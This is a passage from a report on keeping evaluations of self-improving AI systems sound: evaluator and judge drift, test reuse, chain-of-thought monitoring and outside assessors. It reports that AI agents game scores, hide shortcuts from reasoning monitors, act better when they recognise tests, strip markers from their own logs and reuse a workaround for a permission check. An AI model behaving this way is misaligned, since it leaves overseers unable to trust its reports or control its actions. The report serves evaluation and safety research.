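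o3's horizon rose from 94 minutes to 119, although none of these models changed. The new software lowered o3's horizon by 17% on the old tasks and raised it by 3% on the new ones, so no single number describes the software's effect. The differences are small compared with the confidence intervals, but on the old tasks GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher success rates with the old software.

Comparisons between models can change much more. On the original test, GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4. On the revised test, it was 59 times as long, because GPT-4's horizon fell by 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%. This is the most extreme pair. Part of the difference may come from the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found at short task lengths, where a small change in success rate can move the horizon a lot.

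METR kept the old estimates for the three GPT models from before 2023 and joined them to the new ones. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, even though the recent part of the trend had become steeper. But the joined trend can't show how the oldest models would have done on the new tasks.

A self-improving system's archive can hold every earlier version, which makes rescoring easier. But a saved scaffold is not enough to rerun an earlier version if the supplier has withdrawn the language model it depends on. Running the scaffold with a newer model would add another change to the comparison.

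### Keeping some of the tasks

Developers can avoid rerunning old systems by keeping a core set of tasks unchanged and comparing all systems on those tasks alone. This works as long as the tasks still represent the work that matters and no system has seen the answers.

A core can also put scores from different tests on one scale. Educational testers call this *linking* and use it when exam questions change from year to year. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that the link can be either questions that appear on several tests or people who take several tests. The second method suits AI models because one model can answer every question, which is rarely practical for a person.

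A simple form of linking uses odds, the number of passes per failure. Suppose the old system passes 60% of the core tasks, so its odds are 1.5, and the new system passes 75%, so its odds are 3. The new system also passes half of a set of newly written tasks, so its odds there are 1. If the same ability determines success on both sets, the old system's odds on the new tasks should again be half the new system's, or 0.5, which is a pass rate of 33%. We can therefore estimate, without running the old system on the new tasks, that the pass rate on them rose from 33% to 50%.

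Now suppose the core tasks leaked into the new system's training data, and it passes 90% of them instead of 75%. Its odds of passing a core task are then 9 to 1, six times the old system's. It still passes half of the new tasks, so the same calculation gives the old system a pass rate of only 14% on them. The leak therefore exaggerates the estimated gain even on tasks that didn't leak.

Saturation also makes the link unreliable. If the old system fails two of 100 core tasks and the new one fails one, the new system's odds of success are about twice as high. If the new system failed one more task, the odds would be equal, so the estimated gain on all the new tasks depends on a single answer.

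Full linking methods use item response theory to estimate each question's difficulty separately. *Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues) keeps the estimates for old questions fixed when adding a new dataset, so existing scores remain comparable. In tests on more than 400 models, 100 core questions per dataset were enough to predict a model's full score to within two or three points on average. Choosing representative questions worked better than choosing the ones that best separated strong models from weak ones. But the method needed dozens of reference models, and on one set of benchmarks it became reliable only with about 100.

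Leaderboards often have little shared material for comparing scores across versions. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) notes that scores on the first two versions of Hugging Face's leaderboard aren't comparable, and suggests that Big Bench, a benchmark the two versions partly share, could link them.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tried to link METR's original and revised time horizons using seven models scored on both tests. On a logarithmic scale, the slope was 1.206, so when a horizon doubles on the original test, it grows by a factor of about 2.3 on the revised one. Multiplying every old horizon by the same number therefore wouldn't make the two sets match. The slope is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a slope that differs from 1 by 10% would take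 about 31 shared models.

A self-improving system could supply hundreds of shared versions from its archive, but most would probably have similar strengths and weaknesses, so the link might not hold for a different kind of system.

A core can also go out of date quickly. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the task set METR enlarged in January was already nearly saturated. Leaks are also hard to identify. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about seven when METR left out the publicly available tasks. A leak could explain the drop, but Anthropic said it hadn't trained on these tasks. Most of the difference came from RE-Bench problems, and Opus 4.6 is generally good at that kind of optimisation work. A core made up of the public tasks would therefore have favoured this model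 even if nothing had leaked.

### Running both evaluators for a while

The developer can also use an overlap period, scoring each new version with both evaluators before retiring the old evaluator. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* keeps both series of horizons available, and the original series runs to November 2025.

People usually assume that the difference measured during the overlap will last. In the invented example, the evaluators differ by 10 points for the old system and 13 for the new one, so subtracting 10 from every later score would already be wrong by three points for the new system. Leaks of the old tasks also distort the difference, because they raise scores on the old evaluator and make the new one look stricter than it is. If the old tasks saturate, scores on the old evaluator stop rising and the new one looks more and more lenient.

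An overlap is especially useful for AI judges, because a new version of the same model can grade quite differently. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three judges score the same machine-learning research proposals:

| Replacement | Change in average score, in standard deviations | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | More lenient by 0.33 | 37% of the top-scoring proposals changed |
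| Gemma 3 to 4 | Stricter by 0.11, which could be chance | Stricter with weak proposals and more lenient with strong ones |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | More lenient by 0.45 | 93% of proposals got the same score |

"Top-scoring" here means the top 30%. The new Mistral judge would be of little use for guiding a search, although it still wrote a different justification for each proposal. Gemma's average score changed little, but the new version scored the weakest third of proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower and the strongest third 0.43 higher. Subtracting a constant from every score wouldn't correct this. Neither would any formula that uses only the old score, because proposals that tied under the old judge can get different scores from the new one.

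Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of change. If only the average score has changed, the developer can adjust the scores. If the ranking has changed, the developer should rescore the old work or keep the old judge. The developer shouldn't use a judge that no longer separates good work from bad. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 calls to the judges on well-chosen examples are enough to tell these cases apart. They set the thresholds after seeing some of their data, but the same thresholds then gave sensible diagnoses for two further pairs of judges.

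Adjusting scores only partly corrects for a change of evaluator. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4 as the judge, the two versions put 33% of proposals on different sides of the cut-off. Adjustment reduced this to 19%.

The supplier of a judge may also update it without telling anyone, in which case there is no overlap. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes having the current judge regularly regrade a fixed set of human-labelled answers. Changes in the product can't affect those answers, so if the judge's grades move away from the human labels, the judge must have changed. In 60 test runs with an unannounced change of judge, the method detected the change every time and never attributed it to the product. When the grading instructions became stricter, the method identified the cause correctly in 110 of 120 runs.

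A common alternative is to repeat an ordinary significance test after every new grade. In Li's experiments, this raised false alarms in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed. Li's method controls false alarms, but the judge must regrade the fixed answers often enough to reveal a change in its grading before the main monitor reports it as a change in the product. The method can also miss a change if the judge has memorised those answers or has become more lenient only towards newer kinds of work.

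### Comparability, coverage and independence

Two surveys from 2026 turn these concerns into general rules for evaluating self-improving systems. Ren and colleagues treat performance as a path:

m(t) = average score of version t on held-out tasks, with total resources used ≤ B

One proposal is to report a system's score after every round under a stated budget B, not just its highest score. A system that scores 60, 71, 66 and 68 in successive rounds has a peak of 71, but its users get the version that scores 68. The report should also include how many previously solved tasks the system now fails.

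Ren and colleagues' formula uses the same evaluator for every version. If the evaluator changes after the second round, the 71 and the 66 can't be compared directly, and the researcher needs one of the methods above. Ren and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report the judge's exact version, instructions and rubric, and to use a separate judge for the final results. They also want the judge's computing budget reported separately from the agent's, because a score might change when the judge uses more computation on each answer.

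Gong and colleagues define the change in a system's risk using a fixed reference:

change in risk = risk(new version; J*, E*) − risk(old version; J*, E*)

J* is the reference evaluator and E* is the reference environment, such as the tasks and tools. Holding both fixed keeps scores comparable, but the reference covers only failures that somebody thought to test for. Suppose an old coding agent fails five of 50 security tests and a new one fails three, so the new agent looks safer. Someone then writes 20 tests for a failure the original 50 did not cover, sending private files to an outside server, and the new agent fails eight of them.

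Adding the new tests to the old ones raises the new agent's failure rate from 6% to 16%, but the agent may be no more dangerous than its predecessor. If the old agent fails nine of the 20 new tests, the problem already existed and has shrunk slightly. If the old agent fails none, the problem is new. Gong and colleagues therefore recommend keeping old references, rescoring saved versions on new tests, and reporting newly discovered failures separately from changes in risk.

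Coverage is hard to measure because nobody knows how many failures are undiscovered. A team that finds ten failures in one version and five in another may have searched the first one longer. Comparing versions after equal amounts of searching would be fairer, though it still wouldn't show how many failures remain.

Gong and colleagues also want the reference to be independent of the system. Changing the prompt or the judge is not enough to achieve this, because judges can share blind spots. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes a related risk, *meta-evaluation drift*, in which AI judges check other AI judges and increasingly agree with one another while moving away from human judgement. Agreement between the old and new evaluators is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

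Researchers have tried some of these ideas on self-improving systems. Yuan and colleagues compared successive self-rewarding models using GPT-4 as the judge, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine erases a reviewer's scores when that reviewer is replaced. Most of the other evidence comes from simpler settings. Habba and colleagues tested linking on ordinary benchmarks, and Li tested the monitor on streams of chatbot answers and summaries. The recommendations in the two surveys are proposals.

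Zhang and Yang ran a small improvement loop in which a model revised proposals for six rounds using a judge's feedback. They detected no gain specific to that judge. But the experiment could rule out only moderate or large effects, and unlike many self-improving agents, the model didn't carry its context from one round to the next.

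## Which safeguards keep an evaluation sound?

Rescoring old versions and linking tests help only if the individual scores are trustworthy. Developers can keep the evaluator out of the system's reach, limit what the system learns from a hidden test, read the records of its work, and let outsiders check the results. Most of these safeguards are less reliable if the system can tell when it is being tested.

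### Keeping the evaluator separate

Autoresearch, an open-source project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, separates the code an AI agent may edit from the code that scores its work. The agent tries to improve `train.py`, a program that trains a language model for about five minutes per experiment. The project's instructions forbid the agent from changing `prepare.py`, which contains the fixed settings, the data preparation and the function that calculates the score.

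This arrangement keeps a cooperative agent from changing the test while it works on the model, but an agent could ignore the instruction "do not modify". `train.py` stops training when time runs out and calls the scoring function, so an agent could also get a better score without touching `prepare.py` by letting training run too long. This could happen by accident if the agent reorganised the program and stopped counting some of the training time.

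A stricter version would copy only `train.py` to a second machine with a clean `prepare.py`, and a timer outside the agent's code would end the run. A separate program would then load the finished model and score it, because code running in the same program as the scoring function can replace that function in memory, even if the file on disk is locked.

The main drawback of repeating experiments is the computing time. A hundred five-minute experiments take more than eight hours, and repeating them all would double that. If the agent selects only 15 changes to keep, repeating just those experiments adds 75 minutes. AI4AI-Bench retrains every submission from scratch because its purpose is to produce final scores.

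Separation works well against edited tests, leaked answers and false reports, as long as the evidence is also out of the system's reach. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents removed the markers from their own tool use without needing to change the scoring function. Logs of what an agent did therefore need the same protection as the tests. METR's *Updates* summarises an October 2026 post that recommends treating such monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

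A shortcut can also outlast the run in which an agent found it. Gong and colleagues compare two coding agents that both find a way around a permission check. One keeps no record of the workaround, while the other saves it as a reusable skill, gets a high score for the task and uses the skill again. A model trained on the second agent's work may learn the same trick. They suggest building security checks into the selection rule, so that it rejects any candidate that breaks a permission, however well the candidate scores. This works only if someone has written down the permissions beforehand, and a check that is too broad will reject harmless changes.

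Separating an evaluation from the system being evaluated does not fix a bad test. The private tests in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* revealed that many gains existed only on the public score, but they did not prevent those gains.

### How a hidden test wears out

Even a perfectly locked test becomes less informative when a search uses it many times. Suppose a search produces 100 equally good variants of an agent, each with a 50% chance of passing each of 100 hidden items. The number of items a variant passes has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, and the highest of 100 independent results is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore scores about 62%, 12 points above its true rate.

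The inflation depends much more on the number of items than on the number of variants:

| Equally good variants | 100 items | 1,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 points | 2.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 100 | 12 points | 4.0 points | 1.3 points |
| 1,000 | 16 points | 5.1 points | 1.6 points |

These numbers apply when the variants' results are independent. Real variants share most of their code and tend to pass the same tasks, so the inflation is smaller. If every variant passes the same 40 tasks and fails another 40, luck affects only the remaining 20 and adds about 5.5 points to the best score among 100 variants.

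Retesting the winner removes the inflation only while there are fresh items left. Reusing items also inflates scores more when the search uses earlier scores to design later candidates. For example, if 100 answer sheets for 100 yes-or-no questions are filled in at random, their scores differ from 50% by about four points on average. Reversing every answer on the sheets that scored below half brings the average score to about 54%. If the sheets then vote on each question, the majority is right on about 79% of these questions, but it would still get only 50% on new ones.

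The 79% comes only from random guesses and 100 scores. *The Ladder* (Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, 2015) describes this kind of attack on the public leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. A self-improving agent wouldn't have to plan such an attack, because a search that keeps combining whatever scored slightly better does something similar.

#### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to reveal less. The leaderboard shows only the best score so far, and this number changes only when a new submission beats it by more than a fixed step. The new number is also rounded to the nearest multiple of that step. With a step of two points, a series of submissions might look like this:

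| Submission | Score on the hidden test | Score the system sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3% | 70% |
| 2 | 71.6% | 70% |
| 3 | 72.8% | 72% |
| 4 | 66.0% | 72% |
| 5 | 74.9% | 74% |

The system can't tell whether the fourth submission was nearly good enough or terrible. The voting attack fails because the system would need to know which random sheets did slightly better than half. Starting from 70%, the visible score can rise at most 15 times, no matter how many submissions there are. This limits the number of different histories the system could see, and so how closely it could fit its later submissions to the hidden items.

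With *k* submissions and *n* items, Blum and Hardt prove that, with high probability, the visible score stays close to the true score of the best submission so far. With a suitable step, the error is at most a constant times:

(log(k × n) / n)^(1/3)

On a test of 10,000 items, going from ten submissions to 1,000 raises this limit by about 12%. On an ordinary leaderboard, the same change would make the inflation from the voting attack about ten times as large, because it grows roughly with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test items.

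This protection makes feedback coarser, so a system that improves by half a point at a time gets none until it has gained more than two points. The guarantee also covers only the best score, so the Ladder can't be used to measure how much worse the other submissions were. When Blum and Hardt applied a version of their method to submissions from a real Kaggle competition, the ranking changed little, which suggests the coarser feedback would do little harm there.

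The Ladder helps much less when the test is small. In the example with 100 equal variants and 100 items, one variant will probably score around 62%, and a two-point step would let that score onto the leaderboard. The formula allows for this error, since its error limit is large when *n* is 100. Many agent benchmarks have only dozens or hundreds of tasks, so their developers would have to use a very large step or accept a lot of noise.

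#### The reusable holdout

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, allow a wider range of questions. The system can use one set of data freely, and a program guards a second, hidden set. When the system asks how accurate a version is, the program calculates the accuracy on both sets. If the two figures are close, it returns the figure from the open set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden figure with some random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. (The threshold is slightly random too.)

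Suppose the threshold is three points. If a version scores 74% on the open data and 73% on the hidden data, the program returns 74%, and the system learns only that the two scores roughly agree. If a version scores 90% on the open data and 72% on the hidden data, the program might return 71.6%, and the system can see that it has overfitted. Once the budget is used up, the program stops returning scores and the developer needs new hidden data.

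The noise comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person. Here it keeps the answers from depending much on any one test item, which makes it hard to fit a system to the particular items in the hidden set. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of that set, as long as the number of detected cases of overfitting grows no faster than roughly the square of that size.

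Dwork and colleagues showed this on data with random labels, where no method could have a true accuracy above 50%. An analyst who reused an ordinary hidden set to choose variables got an apparent accuracy of about 63%, while the reusable holdout correctly gave about 50%. But the reusable holdout needs a lot of data, and an agent benchmark whose tasks each take hours would rarely have enough.

#### Other routes to the answers

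Both guarantees assume that the test items are a random sample of the work that matters, and that the system learns about them only through the program's replies. The second assumption often fails for AI agents. The language model may have seen the tasks in training, or the agent may find solutions online. Error messages can reveal the expected result. A developer can also pass on information about the test by reading failed tasks and then writing general advice for the agent.

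Suppose a system can solve half of the tasks in some field, but the answers to 20% of the hidden test have leaked. It passes all the leaked tasks and half the others, for a score of 60%. The Ladder and the reusable holdout could both report this 60% accurately, because it isn't the result of chance. They help keep reported scores accurate for the test, but they can't correct for a test that no longer represents the tasks in the field.

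### Reading transcripts and reasoning

An agent can score 100% by solving the tasks or by storing the answers, and its transcript, the record of everything it wrote and did, often shows which. Reading transcripts can also catch problems other than cheating. In one pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit too low and mistook the resulting failures for a finding.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and this text (called a *chain of thought*, or CoT) is often surprisingly frank. *CoT Monitoring* reports that a frontier model's reasoning commonly stated its intention to subvert a task and explained how. There is a plausible reason for this. A language model's next step depends on what it has already written, so reasoning that leads to a hack should usually satisfy:

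P(hack | reasoning) > P(genuine fix | reasoning)

Someone who has read the model's reasoning should expect a hack more than an honest repair. During the training of a frontier model, a simple GPT-4o monitor was very effective at spotting reward hacking by reading the model's reasoning. GPT-4o was much weaker than today's models, which is encouraging for developers who need a cheap monitor.

People still have to check what the monitor flags. Suppose an agent cheats in 100 of 10,000 runs, and the monitor catches 90% of these but also flags 2% of honest runs. It flags 90 cheating runs and 198 honest ones. Reading 288 transcripts is far less work than reading 10,000, but a developer who automatically discarded every flagged run would mostly be discarding honest ones.

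#### What happens when the reasoning affects the reward

Training a model not to write about cheating may teach it to stop mentioning shortcuts rather than to stop taking them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case where this happened by accident at Google. A penalty for taking shortcuts was meant to apply to a model's behaviour, but in one training run it also applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the rate of unmentioned shortcuts rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

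Anyone who relied on the reasoning alone would have thought the penalty had worked. Google cites the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The researchers could see the change only because they could detect shortcuts that the model didn't mention, so a developer who monitors reasoning also needs to monitor actions.

Leaving the reasoning out of the reward may not be enough either. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes small experiments in which models lost reward if their final output mentioned that they had cheated. The models then stopped mentioning the cheating in their reasoning as well, though only the output was penalised. The note states a suspicion that the same thing happens in realistic training, but the experiments used toy environments and don't show this.

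Other companies have made mistakes like Google's. In training Claude Mythos, Anthropic accidentally exposed about 8% of the model's reasoning to the reward function, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed a smaller amount of Opus 4.6's reasoning. At OpenAI, some AI judges used in training could read the reasoning of the models they graded.

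The effects aren't always as bad as in Google's case. OpenAI published evidence that its mistake had not made the models harder to monitor, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Perhaps the effect depends on whether a judge only sees the reasoning or also deducts points for what it finds there. Either way, companies that want to rely on reasoning need an automatic check on what reaches the reward function, because several have failed to notice such errors.

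The monitoring software can also have weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research each lent an employee to a three-week effort to get past OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and the pair found a number of new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March 2026 found several. Three weeks of one or two people's time is a small effort compared with the harm of trusting a monitor that doesn't work.

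### When a model recognises a test

A test shows a developer only how a model behaves during the test. If the model behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it, even a completely accurate score and transcript can give a false picture of how it behaves in ordinary use.

Models were already fairly good at recognising tests in 2025. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, had them classify records of tests and of real use. Given one record of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. Today's models are probably better at this.

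Recognising a test doesn't by itself mean that a model behaves differently. A 2026 investigation by AISI shows how hard it can be to separate the two. AISI replayed an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project during a test. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. So they may have been better behaved, more suspicious, or both. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real and unrelated person didn't lower its attack rate, which suggests that its behaviour in this scenario didn't depend simply on whether it thought the victim was real. (It may also not have believed the statement.)

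To illustrate how much recognising tests could distort a result, suppose a model cheats on 10% of the tasks it believes are real and 1% of those it believes are tests. Suppose it also recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests.

| | Measured cheating rate in tests | Cheating rate in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.8% | 9.1% |
| New version that recognises 95% of tests | 1.5% | 9.1% |

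The test understates the original model's cheating by a factor of more than three. The new version seems to cheat half as much as the original, although the two behave exactly the same in real use.

A self-improving system could drift toward behaving well only in tests without any plan to deceive. A variant that does this gets the same score as one that always behaves well, so selecting by score doesn't favor the second. Gong and colleagues caution that existing studies of models that behave differently under observation don't show this tendency building up over successive updates. Cotra (2026) has a related worry in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. When companies use benchmarks to measure alignment (whether a model does what people intend), it is hard to tell whether training improved the models or just taught them to do well on those benchmarks.

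Evaluators can discard runs in which a model says it is in a test, but this misses runs in which the model suspects a test and doesn't mention it. Building tests from real tasks makes them harder to recognise, and checking a sample of real use avoids the problem almost entirely. But real tasks can contain private information, and they rarely come with a known right answer.

Locks on the test files still work if the model knows it is in a test, but that knowledge can invalidate the evidence that the locks are strong enough. If a model never tries to break out during a security test, it may be unable to, it may not want to, or it may know that someone is watching.

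### Outside assessors

A developer has reasons to want good results, and can make many of the choices that affect a score without anyone noticing. For example, it can repeat a run until the result looks better, or leave a leaked task in the test. An outside assessor can look for such choices, but only with enough access to see how the developer produced the score.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It says that assessors need expertise, including an understanding of how evaluations go wrong. They also need independence, so they shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's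 own risk team.

#### The right to publish

METR set out its approach to these assessments in October 2026, and two of its reviews of Anthropic's August risk report show how much the terms of a review can differ. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used the earlier arrangement, while the November assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research used the new one.

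| | Earlier terms | Terms for the November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Anthropic's internal risk report | Extensive non-public data and interviews with staff |
| Could Anthropic block publication? | Yes | No |
| Could Anthropic remove passages? | Yes, any part | Yes, if the information wasn't public |
| What could readers learn about removals? | Anthropic made none | Whether Anthropic had removed anything, and which conclusions relied on it |

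Anthropic didn't use its veto or remove anything from the earlier review. But a veto can affect what readers see even if the company behaves well in every case they can observe. Suppose an assessor writes ten reports and the company blocks the three worst. Readers see seven fairly favourable reports and have no way to know about the other three.

The right to disclose removals partly solves this problem. Readers of METR's November assessment know how much they are taking on trust, though they still can't check the reasoning. An assessor with publication rights can also disagree in public, as METR did over Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research.

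Cotra thinks trusting an assessor's judgement isn't good enough yet. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and they can't develop any if the evidence stays hidden. Accountants can certify a company's books without publishing every invoice because accounting already has settled methods. Anthropic replies, in effect, that some of the evidence would help malicious actors or competitors. That is a good reason to withhold details of how to train a better model, but a much weaker reason to withhold how many runs a developer discarded or who wrote the scoring rubric.

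#### Independence and influence

Critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this role. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR discloses that its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

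METR doesn't accept money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier ones, but it uses large amounts of free access to their models, which it would otherwise have to buy. In August it announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months, which should help with staffing but not with evaluators' social ties to the companies. Barring evaluators from assessing companies where they have close friends would help more, though it could exclude some of the people who understand the systems best.

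The lack of authority is harder to solve by private agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded assessors to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that embedded assessors may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in the company's decisions.

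Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, suggests that assessors try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. This approach would suit many questions about evaluators. For example, a developer might claim that no agent could write to the test files during the search, or that it scored the final version once on tasks that nobody had used before. An outsider with access can check either claim in a few days. Cotra notes that companies rarely make claims precise enough for this, but an assessor could ask for them.

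Assessors can also find problems that nobody at the company has noticed, which is useful even if they can't force a change. In an earlier review, METR's follow-up questions helped Anthropic discover internal miscommunications about whether its training methods could make models' reasoning harder to monitor.

The timing of evaluations matters especially for self-improving systems, because they can change many times between public releases. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* therefore assessed companies rather than individual models, and METR designed the assessment to be repeated at regular intervals. The report examined whether the AI agents working inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to operate without people's knowledge or permission.

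Other companies are following, with some differences. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

#### What the law requires

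Most of these arrangements are voluntary. Anthropic also cites the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the pledge isn't legally binding. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments, but doesn't require them to use any.

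Illinois goes further with a law signed in July, which makes it the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). This answers part of Gyges's objection, since a company can't simply cancel a legally required audit. But if time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow eightfold between audits, and a self-improving system could replace its own evaluator hundreds of times.
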